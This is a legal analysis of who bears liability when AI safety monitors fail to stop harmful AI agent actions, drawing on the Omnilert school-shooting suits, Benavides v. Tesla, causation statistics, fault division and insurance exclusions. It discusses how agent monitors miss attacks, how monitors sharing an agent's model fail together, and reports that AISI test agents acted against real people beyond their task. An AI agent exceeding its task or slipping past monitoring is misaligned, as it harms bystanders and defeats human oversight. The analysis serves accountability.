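On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school's Omnilert software, which analyses camera footage for visible guns, raised no alarm before the shooting. Days later, the district began piloting Evolv's scanners at the school, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

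Antonyous Henin, a student shot in the arm at Antioch High, has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company accused of installing Omnilert's gun detection software. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the system was marketed as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and with "unparalleled reliability". NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies* quotes his lawyer as saying there was "no warning that it might fail". According to NDTV, the lawsuit also alleges that the software had known limits related to lighting and camera placement.

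Omnilert denies that anything malfunctioned. In a statement published in WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company*, it says its software "was not present in the area of the shooting" because of a decision by the school district. If that is right, a claim that the software was badly designed looks weak, since better software could not have detected a gun that no connected camera showed. Henin would have a stronger argument that somebody should have warned the district about the gap. Omnilert could answer that the district already knew, because it had chosen which areas to cover.

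The advertising could matter even if the software worked. Henin may never have read it, but he could try to show that the district relied on it in deciding that it didn't need metal detectors. Because he was physically injured, he also avoids the limits on recovering financial losses that would block claims by many victims of AI agents.

No court had ruled on these arguments by September 2026, when *Security Business* described the case as a coming test of the law on AI security tools. Omnilert had not yet filed its answer when WPLN reported on the suit. Escalante's parents have instead sued the school district and the Nashville government, partly because the detection system failed, according to the *Nashville Scene*. The defendants in each of these lawsuits can try to blame someone the plaintiff has not sued.

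## Proving causation and dividing the loss

A plaintiff who proves that a safety tool was defective, or that a firm was careless to rely on it, must also prove that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm. At Antioch High School, even if Omnilert's cameras had covered the cafeteria and its software had spotted the gun, somebody would still have had to see the alert and stop the student before he fired.

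Proving that a monitor's failure caused a loss is harder than proving that a broken wheel caused a crash. The wheel in MacPherson's car caused the crash directly, but a monitor that misses a fake invoice only fails to stop an agent that was already about to pay it. The victim therefore has to show that a better monitor would have flagged the payment before the money left. If the firm sends its alerts to a person, the victim also has to show that this person would have read the alert in time and blocked the payment.

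Suppose a payment has an 80% chance of being flagged, a flag has an 80% chance of then being read in time, and the reader has a 75% chance of then blocking the payment. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only 48%. The victim has to prove that causation is more likely than not, a standard English law calls the *balance of probabilities*. In a Tesla case discussed below, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) restated the rule that a judge must find for the defendant if the odds are at best even.

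### How every victim can lose

Suppose a firm uses a monitor that catches 30% of harmful actions, when a careful firm would have used one that catches 60%. Out of 100 harmful actions, the firm's monitor misses 70, while the better one would have missed 40. The firm's carelessness therefore causes 30 accidents, or $1.5 million of harm at $50,000 each.

All 70 victims sue. If the better monitor catches everything the weak one does plus another 30 actions, it would have protected 30 of the 70 victims, or 43%. Nobody knows which 30, so each victim has a 43% chance of being one of them. All 70 lose because none can show that the better monitor would probably have protected them.

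The result changes abruptly if the better monitor catches a little more.

| What a careful firm's monitor would catch | Accidents prevented, out of 70 | Each victim's chance of being protected | Harm the firm caused | Damages it owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 43% | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 70% | 40 | 57% | $2 million | $3.5 million |

In the second row all 70 victims win, including the 30 whom the better monitor would not have protected. The outcome changes when the better monitor's catch rate passes 65%. A firm with no monitor would also lose to all 100 of its victims, because the 60% monitor would have protected 60 of them.

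These figures depend on the two monitors overlapping completely. If they work independently, the better monitor would have caught 60% of the 70 actions that the weak one missed, which is 42. Each victim would then have a 60% chance that the better monitor would have caught the action that harmed them, and would win, although the catch rates are unchanged. An expert who quotes only the catch rates has therefore not shown whether the better monitor would probably have prevented the harm.

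Victims of AI accidents may be able to avoid relying on statistics. If the firm recorded the agent's proposed action and the monitor's input, an expert can run the same action through the better monitor. If that monitor flags the action, the result is evidence about this particular accident rather than an average. The vendor may have withdrawn that version of the monitor, however, and an agent that was blocked once might have tried another route. Even so, the test gives much better evidence than a patient usually has about what an earlier diagnosis would have achieved. A victim whose accident left no usable log must still rely on the 43% figure.

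### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by treating the lost chance itself as the harm, an approach called *loss of chance*. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer in time. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the doctor's carelessness, and Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for his death.

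Under the same approach, each of the 70 victims would receive 43% of $50,000, or about $21,400. The firm would pay $1.5 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. If courts awarded partial damages for lost chances below 50% but still awarded full damages above 50%, firms would pay for more harm than they caused overall.

Loss of chance probably won't help most victims of AI accidents. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, and other American states disagree about whether to allow loss-of-chance claims even in malpractice cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected such a claim by three votes to two, after a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. English law does compensate some lost financial opportunities, such as a client's chance of negotiating a better deal if a solicitor had given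 proper advice.

There are reasons to treat medicine differently. A patient goes to a doctor to improve their chances, and doctors have survival figures for large groups of similar patients. The victim of an AI agent never asked the monitor's vendor for protection, and the vendor's average may be a poor guide to the victim's own chance.

### Would the driver have paid attention?

The hardest part of proving causation is often showing how a person would have behaved. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and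 Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

One of their complaints was about the system that checked whether drivers were paying attention. After three warnings, it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. But a driver could restore Autopilot by pulling over and parking briefly, and McGee restored it in 2.5 minutes on average. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another.

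The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, said that Tesla should have locked McGee out for a week after a strikeout. Tesla replied that lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear Moore's theory. She reasoned that either the threat of a lockout would have made McGee more careful, or he would have kept misusing Autopilot and probably been locked out.

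Moore's evidence was fairly weak, because his "empirical study" consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla had since introduced a seven-day suspension itself, and Bloom thought this undermined Tesla's claim that there was no evidence a suspension would work.

Bloom's reasoning is more convincing about whether Autopilot would have been on than about whether McGee would have been watching the road. Tesla pointed out that one of the plaintiffs' experts had called it speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Bloom accepted that no design could have guaranteed he would leave the phone alone, but the plaintiffs needed only enough evidence for a jury to find that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash.

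A similar dispute could arise when a person reviews a monitor's alerts. If the reviewer had blocked 90 of the last 100 payments the monitor flagged, the victim could argue convincingly that one more alert would have prevented the loss. If the reviewer had approved all 100 within seconds, they would probably have approved the harmful payment too, even if a better monitor had flagged it.

### When ignoring an alert breaks the causal chain

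Tesla also argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. American lawyers call a later act a *superseding cause* if it is so unexpected or blameworthy that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer held responsible. Ordinary carelessness by the later person usually isn't enough, especially if the precaution was meant to guard against that carelessness.

In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site. He hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable for failing to put up a proper barrier, because a careless driver entering the site was exactly the danger that a barrier should have prevented.

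Actual knowledge of the danger can change who is liable. In *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances* (1962), a nurse put chemical heating blocks directly against the skin of a young girl who had nearly drowned, burning her badly. A fireman had activated the blocks and handed them to the nurse, and there was evidence that he had learned in training that they needed insulation. The same New York court held that if he knew of the danger and said nothing while the nurse applied the blocks, the manufacturer would not be liable for its inadequate warning.

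A monitor vendor whose tool sends a clear alert on time doesn't need to argue about superseding causes. It was not careless, so the victim's claim is against the firm that ignored the alert. The difficult cases are those in which the vendor and the firm both made mistakes:

- **A buried alert.** The monitor flags the fake invoice along with 5,000 harmless ones, and a tired reviewer overlooks it. If the vendor was careless to design it that way, the reviewer's mistake is foreseeable, and the vendor should remain liable.
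- **An alert that someone understood.** The monitor gives a late or badly worded warning, but the reviewer realises that the invoice is fake and approves it anyway. If the reviewer is working with the fraudster, this will often break the chain, unless the vendor sold the monitor to catch dishonest staff.

A reviewer who understands the warning but does nothing out of laziness falls between these cases. *McLaughlin* suggests that this failure breaks the chain of causation. But courts can now divide damages by percentage, so they have less reason to let one party's mistake excuse everyone else's. Bloom took this approach before the Tesla trial when she held that the evidence did not make McGee the only legal cause.

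### Dividing a $1 million loss

Under *comparative fault*, the jury or judge assigns each party at fault a percentage of the blame. An injured person's own share reduces their damages, so someone who is 10% responsible for a $1 million loss can recover at most $900,000. Many American states allow no recovery once that share reaches half or, in some of them, exceeds half. A stranger injured by an AI agent will usually have no share of the blame.

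Suppose such a stranger loses $1 million, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the user firm, 30% to the monitor vendor and 20% to the model developer. If all three companies can pay, the stranger collects $1 million under any of the usual rules, but if one company can't, the result depends on the rule.

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from any one of the three. A company that pays more than its share can then claim partial repayment, called *contribution*, from the others. If the user firm pays everything, it can claim $300,000 from the vendor and $200,000 from the developer. Under *several-only liability*, each company owes the victim only its own share. England generally uses joint and several liability, and so does the EU's new product liability directive. American states vary widely, and many combine the two.

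Now suppose that the vendor is insolvent, with no assets or insurance.

| Rule | Victim collects | User firm finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, solvent companies split the missing share | $1,000,000 | $714,286 | $285,714 |
| Joint and several, user firm pays first and bears the missing share | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Several-only | $700,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

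The first row divides the vendor's $300,000 between the remaining companies in the ratio 5 to 2, in proportion to their fault. Several-only liability leaves the loss with the victim, the only person in the example with no fault. The usual argument for several-only liability is that a developer with 20% of the blame should not have to pay $1 million just because it is the richest defendant. That would be unfair, but splitting the missing share reduces the unfairness and still compensates the victim in full.

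Some states make only the main wrongdoer jointly liable. In Texas, for instance, a defendant's share of the blame generally must exceed 50%. The user firm in this example has exactly 50%, so it would owe $500,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of blame from the developer to the user firm, the user firm would also have to cover the vendor's share, for a total of $810,000.

### The division in Benavides v. Tesla

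In August 2025, the Florida jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was $19.5 million of the parents' losses and $23.1 million of Angulo's (Insurance Journal, 2026). Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him most of the blame.

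The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The percentages of fault did not reduce this award, because it punished only Tesla's conduct. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly twice the value the jury had put on the plaintiffs' losses, even though it bore a third of the blame. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

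Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

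This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker answer to the claim that Autopilot should not have worked on that road at all. Tesla had said that Autopilot's steering was meant for highways and limited-access roads, and there was evidence that two other manufacturers already restricted their systems to suitable roads. Tesla says the comparison is unfair because those systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

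The division of fault could also affect the punitive damages. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it actually owes, or about $128 million. If the cap were instead three times the full value of the losses, it would be $387 million, and the award would stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

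The verdict shows how a jury might divide blame between the user and the maker of an automated system, but its percentages are a poor guide to other cases. McGee was a private driver who admitted that he wasn't watching the road. A jury might assign much less blame to a company that bought a monitor and followed the vendor's instructions.

### Caps and indemnities

The companies' contracts can shift the loss again after a court has divided the blame. In the $1 million example, suppose the vendor is solvent but its contract with the user firm caps its liability at $50,000. The victim collects the full $1 million from the user firm under joint and several liability. The user firm then recovers $200,000 from the developer but only $50,000 of the vendor's $300,000 share, so it bears $750,000 of the loss. This assumes that the cap covers contribution claims and that a court enforces it. New York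 courts would not enforce a cap protecting a grossly negligent alarm company.

The user firm would have been better off if the victim had sued the vendor. The cap does not bind the victim, so the vendor would have had to pay the victim in full and could then have claimed $500,000 from the user firm and $200,000 from the developer. The cap would also not have affected the user firm under several-only liability, because the victim would have had to collect the vendor's $300,000 share from the vendor.

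An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Contribution normally follows each party's share of the blame, but an indemnity can transfer a party's whole share to a company that was not to blame for it. Suppose the user firm accepted terms that indemnify the developer against claims like this one. The table shows what each company finally pays if the victim has collected $1 million from the user firm.

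| Contract terms | User firm | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 cap for the vendor | $750,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| The same cap, plus an indemnity for the developer | $950,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The user firm's share of the blame is 50% in every row. The firm could instead negotiate an indemnity from the vendor, but the indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. If the vendor is insolvent and its creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, a $300,000 indemnity is worth $30,000.

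### Insurance and the 2026 AI exclusions

A company might expect its insurer to pay most of this, since many American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the company's right to recover from others, but the same $50,000 cap applies.

Insurers used to say little about AI in their policies. The law firm Fenwick says they are moving towards stating expressly what they cover and, more often, what they exclude. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes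 Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new exclusions.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI. It covers any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits. It is less clear whether a monitor that answers only "allow" or "block" does, but the vendor may gain little by arguing that it doesn't. If the agent caused the injury, the insurer can still say that the loss arose from generative AI.

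Buying the AI from an outside supplier may not help the user firm either. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions do not distinguish between a company's internal AI tools and outside suppliers' services. It also reports that regulators had approved more than 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%.

Cyber insurance or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers failures of software and services, may still pay for some AI losses that another policy excludes (Jones Day, 2026). But errors-and-omissions policies often exclude bodily injury. A firm whose AI-controlled robot injures a pedestrian could therefore be covered by neither the policy with the AI exclusion nor its errors-and-omissions policy, while a firm whose AI agent loses a client's money might still be covered.

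The victim may also recover less if the firm has no insurance. Suppose the user firm in the $1 million example is an uninsured start-up with $200,000 left, and the vendor is insolvent too. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $200,000 from the start-up and the other $800,000 from the developer. Under several-only liability, the developer owes only its own $200,000, and the victim collects $400,000 in total.

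## Applying the doctrines to a firm that uses a third-party AI monitor

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a firm reasonably relied on another company's AI monitor. Lawyers have to predict the answer from older cases about brakes, audits, alarms and medical software.

Two American decisions about AI are fairly close to this situation. In a New York federal case described in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the government used ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers to make decisions without meaningful human review, then blamed the software for the errors. The court refused to let the government escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", a tool it had chosen. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce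 such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent.

So a firm can't pass its responsibility to its software, but serious efforts to prevent errors can help its defence. Neither case involved a third-party monitor.

### How monitors work and how often they fail

Developers now typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. The monitor reads the agent's actions, written reasoning, or both. It can catch honest mistakes and unauthorised actions. Developers use it alongside ordinary network security.

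Some commercial products add human reviewers. Omnilert's gun detector is one example, although it watches school cameras rather than another AI system. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that the software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the alert before sending it to the school, where officials decide whether to involve the police. A vendor that works this way sells a service as well as software, so a victim might sue over a careless reviewer even if the software has no defect.

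A monitor's vendor will often promise less in the contract than in its advertising. Software vendors commonly refuse to guarantee that a product is free of errors, and they cap their liability to the customer, as alarm companies do. A customer with bargaining power could ask for a minimum catch rate on its own kind of task, notice of updates, and access to test results.

A catch rate means little without details of the test behind it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one monitor missed less than 1% of harmful actions in AISI's standard tests but 23% in its hardest. In the running example, with 100 harmful actions a year, the first rate would mean at most one accident and the second 23 accidents, costing $1.15 million. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. AISI tested a single retired monitor on an agent instructed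 to cause harm, so neither figure predicts how monitors perform in ordinary use.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A firm that has an accident after these publications will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect its monitor to miss things.

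### Five versions of one accident

Suppose the firm in the running example manages office buildings. Its agent pays suppliers, answers tenants' messages and controls the heating and water. One night the agent opens a valve and floods a neighbour's home, causing $50,000 of damage. The firm bought its monitor from a vendor, and a certifier approved the firm's oversight of the agent. Because the flood damaged property, the limits on claims for purely financial loss do not apply to the neighbour's claim.

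The table shows the likely result for five different reasons why the monitor did not prevent the flood.

| What went wrong | User firm | Vendor | Certifier | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed a new kind of mistake | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Whether anyone left out a reasonable precaution |
| The vendor had never tested it for this job | Probably liable | Liable if it should have warned the firm | Liable if it carelessly approved this use | Scope of the reliance |
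| Staff ignored its alert | Almost certainly liable | Not liable if the alert was clear | Usually not liable | Response to a red flag |
| The vendor overstated its accuracy | Depends on the firm's own checks | Probably liable | Liable if it vouched for the figure without checking | False information |
| It runs on the same model as the agent | Liable if a better check was affordable | Liable if it hid an important weakness | Liable if it carelessly called the monitor independent | Value of the second check |

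#### A new kind of mistake

In this version, the vendor tested the monitor on building controls, the firm followed the instructions, and the advertised 90% catch rate was accurate. The agent caused the flood with a series of commands that each looked routine but that nobody had seen combined before.

If everyone took reasonable care, the neighbour bears the loss. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, identifies this as one of two narrow gaps in existing law but expects such cases to be rare, because the harm can usually be traced to a company's failure in design, testing, selection or supervision. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents.

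The neighbour could reply that the flood was foreseeable, even if the commands were not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell in and exploded, burning him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. Flooding is an obvious danger of letting software control water. Monroy similarly warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

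The neighbour still has to identify something the firm should have done differently. The best option may have been to limit what the agent could do rather than to use a better monitor. If a $10,000 device that shuts off the water after a set volume would have prevented this $50,000 flood and others like it, the firm may have been careless to rely on the monitor alone.

AISI's response to its own accident gives this argument some support. During a test of hacking skills, its AI agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had introduced real-time monitoring, restricted the agents' internet access and reassessed its test design. A building manager faces smaller risks and wouldn't need all of these measures, but an expert witness could cite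 AISI's response as an example of a careful organisation treating monitoring as only one of several precautions.

#### A job the vendor never tested

Suppose the vendor tested the monitor only on payments and messages, but the firm later gave its agent control of the water and kept the same monitor. This resembles the claim that the Alabama clinic used HeartWise's screening programme on a patient too young for it. The firm is probably liable, because the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the monitor works when the agent controls valves.

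The firm could argue, correctly, that an untested monitor is better than none, since one that catches even half of the dangerous commands would prevent half of the floods. Whether this argument succeeds should depend on what else the firm did. The firm has a good defence if a caretaker still checked the valves every evening and the monitor was an extra, but the argument fails if the firm stopped the caretaker's rounds because it had a monitor.

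A monitor's tested domain may also be hard to identify. A crane has a maximum load printed on it, but a monitor that reads text will give a verdict on almost anything, including commands it was never tested on. If the vendor advertised the monitor as suitable for any agent, the firm's mistake in using it outside its tested domain is easier to excuse, and the vendor's legal position is weaker.

The vendor may also have known about the new use, because the valve commands passed through its own software, whereas a drug company doesn't see each prescription. Requiring vendors to study every customer's traffic would be expensive and might breach confidentiality. An automatic notice that the vendor has not tested this type of command would cost much less, so a court could reasonably expect one.

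The certifier is not liable if it approved the agent before the firm connected it to the valves and stated this in its report. If the report covered building controls but the certifier never asked for the relevant tests, the neighbour could sue the certifier for careless inspection under section 324A, as long as one of the section's further conditions is also met, such as the firm's reliance on the report.

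#### An alert that nobody read

Here the monitor flagged the command in time and referred it to the employee on duty, who ignored it. The firm's defense is weakest here. It is liable for its employee's carelessness, and an alert about an open valve is an obvious red flag. The vendor's tool worked, so the vendor should escape liability unless it designed the alert badly. The certifier should too, unless it had seen evidence that staff routinely left alerts unread.

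The firm might say that it received too many false alarms. Suppose that each year the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes per alert and $40 an hour for staff time, reading them all would take about 840 hours and cost about $34,000. The 90 real alerts could prevent $4.5 million of harm, so in this example the number of false alarms would not excuse the firm for leaving alerts unread.

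Several pending lawsuits accuse OpenAI of failing to act on warnings from its own systems or staff. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the province's lawsuit, examined in Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June and chose not to tell the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the allegation that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Survivors who sued separately call this a "conscious decision", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

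In another case, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing over his conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that those systems "tracked but never stopped" Adam's decline.

According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI faces a similar claim over a shooting at Florida State University and argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A flagged message doesn't prove that someone will commit a crime. Courts also often hold that there is no duty to stop someone else from doing harm, and Sharma notes that no court has applied the duty alleged in British Columbia's suit to an AI company.

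This defence would help the building manager much less, because its own agent opened the valve. The neighbour is complaining about harm the firm's system caused, not about the firm's failure to stop a stranger.

Staff can also mishandle a false alarm. In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, and police handcuffed and searched four teenagers. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee, officials had already cancelled the alert, but poor communication let the armed response go ahead. The students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials adopted the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

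The students also want the court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. If the court grants that order, it will have to consider which procedures are adequate, which could help later courts judge firms that use AI monitors.

#### An inflated catch rate

In the fourth version, the vendor advertised a 90% catch rate, but the true rate is 70%. The vendor is probably liable if it knew the advertised figure was false or was careless about it. The neighbour may have a claim under section 311 of the *Restatement* even without having seen the advertisement, because the firm relied on it.

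The neighbour must also show that the truth would have made a difference. The firm has 30 accidents a year with a monitor that catches 70%, and would have had 10 with one that really caught 90%. If the better monitor catches everything the weaker one does, it would have protected 20 of the 30 victims. Each victim therefore has a two-in-three chance of having been protected, which is enough to prove causation. But if no monitor on the market was better than 70%, the neighbour would need to show that the true figure would have led the firm to add another check or keep the agent away from the valves.

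The vendor's best defence is that its monitor did catch 90% in some test, and AISI's results show that this could easily happen. The defence should fail if the vendor knew that its test was much easier than its customers' work and let them believe otherwise.

A vendor that corrects its advertising after an accident doesn't necessarily admit fault. After the shooting at Antioch High School, Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and added disclosures about false alerts. Antonyous Henin's lawyers call this an implicit admission. But Security Business notes that American courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as evidence of liability, because allowing it would discourage companies from making them. Whether this rule covers changes to a website is an open question in Henin's case.

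The firm was deceived, but it may also have been careless. If it had tried the monitor on 50 known harmful actions, a monitor that catches 90% of them would have missed about five, and one that catches 70% would have missed about 15. A large firm would struggle to explain why it skipped such a cheap test. A small firm could say that it lacked the skill to design one and had trusted a certifier instead. That argument would not protect it if the court treated oversight as a non-delegable duty, because the firm would then be liable for the vendor's carelessness.

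A certifier that repeated the 90% figure as its own finding without testing it would be in a similar position to Touche, which certified that a balance sheet matched books it may never have checked. The certifier would be much safer from liability if its report said that the figure came from the vendor.

#### A monitor that shares the agent's model

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses *substrate* to mean the technical components an AI system depends on, including its underlying model, training data, tools and hosting. A monitor and an agent that share a substrate tend to fail together. For example, if the agent misunderstands a valve's label, the monitor may misunderstand it in the same way.

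Their formula for this is simple when the agent and the monitor each get the same share of cases wrong, *p*:

Chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two always go wrong together.

Suppose 1,000 of the firm's tasks each year are difficult, and the agent and the monitor each misjudge 10% of them. The agent therefore makes 100 harmful mistakes. The table shows how many the monitor misses.

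| Correlation (ρ) | Mistakes the monitor misses, out of 100 | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 0.2 | 28 | $1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 55 | $2.75 million |
| 1 | 100 | $5 million |

The monitor is right on 90% of difficult tasks in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 45% of this agent's mistakes.

Buying more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that when every pair of monitors has a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent ones. Choosing a different model may not fully solve it either. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, and an older experiment in which 27 programs written separately to the same specification often failed on the same inputs.

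The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but the estimate depends on values they assumed rather than measured. For example, they assume that when an AI auditor comes from the same model family as the agent, 90% of the auditor's failures share a cause with the agent's.

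A firm that knew its agent and monitor shared a model, or would have learned this by asking, may be liable if it could have afforded a more independent check. But using the same model is not always careless, because the most capable model available may be the best monitor even of its own copies. If it would miss 28 mistakes and a weaker model from another company would miss 40, the firm should choose the more capable model. The firm would be careless to assume that a 90% figure measured on other agents also applied to its own.

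The vendor should tell customers which model its monitor uses and when that changes. It might reasonably object that the customer created the overlap by later switching its agent to the same model. The certifier has less excuse, because it can read the documents for both systems. If the certifier described the monitor as an independent safeguard without asking which model each system used, the neighbour would have a good argument that the certifier was careless.

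### Where the older cases stop helping

A court can compare a doctor with other doctors, and an auditor with professional auditing standards, but there is no settled equivalent for monitoring AI agents. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still described plans to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is therefore hard for either a firm or a victim to prove whether the firm did what the profession expects.

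Both sides will depend on expert witnesses, and victims may have trouble finding them. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations. Some of these people may still own shares in those companies, and the organisations need the companies' cooperation to access their models.

A monitor can also become less effective without being altered, if the firm upgrades the agent to a newer model that is harder to monitor. Lifts and fire extinguishers do not have this problem. A court that asks only whether the monitor has changed since its last test would miss it. The firm should treat an upgrade of the agent as a new decision to rely on the monitor, and test the monitor again.

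The most important difference may be scale. A mechanic who repairs one set of brakes badly endangers one driver, but a fault in a popular monitor affects every customer at once. Matthews reports that Omnilert says more than 600 schools have used its technology. Attacks can also spread through shared software. HR Dive cites a report that hackers exploited LiteLLM, an open-source interface for several AI platforms, affecting "thousands" of companies.

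Suppose a faulty update disables a monitor for a month, causing $375,000 of extra harm at each of 600 firms like the one in the running example, or $225 million in total. If the vendor has $10 million of insurance and no other money, the victims can recover about 4% of their losses from the vendor. Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability is more convincing here than it was for a single audit report, especially if the losses are purely financial.

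Repeated failures can also strengthen victims' claims. A single missed command could fall within the 10% miss rate that the vendor disclosed, but identical misses at 50 firms suggest a design fault. The vendor is usually the only company that can see the pattern, so it should warn its other customers after the first few reports. If it doesn't, later victims have a stronger claim than the first ones.

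### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

An American judge can grant summary judgment against a victim who has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that an AI model's clearly flawed behaviour should by itself be enough evidence for the case to reach a jury. Even without hearing an expert, the jury could then find the developer careless, but it would not have to.

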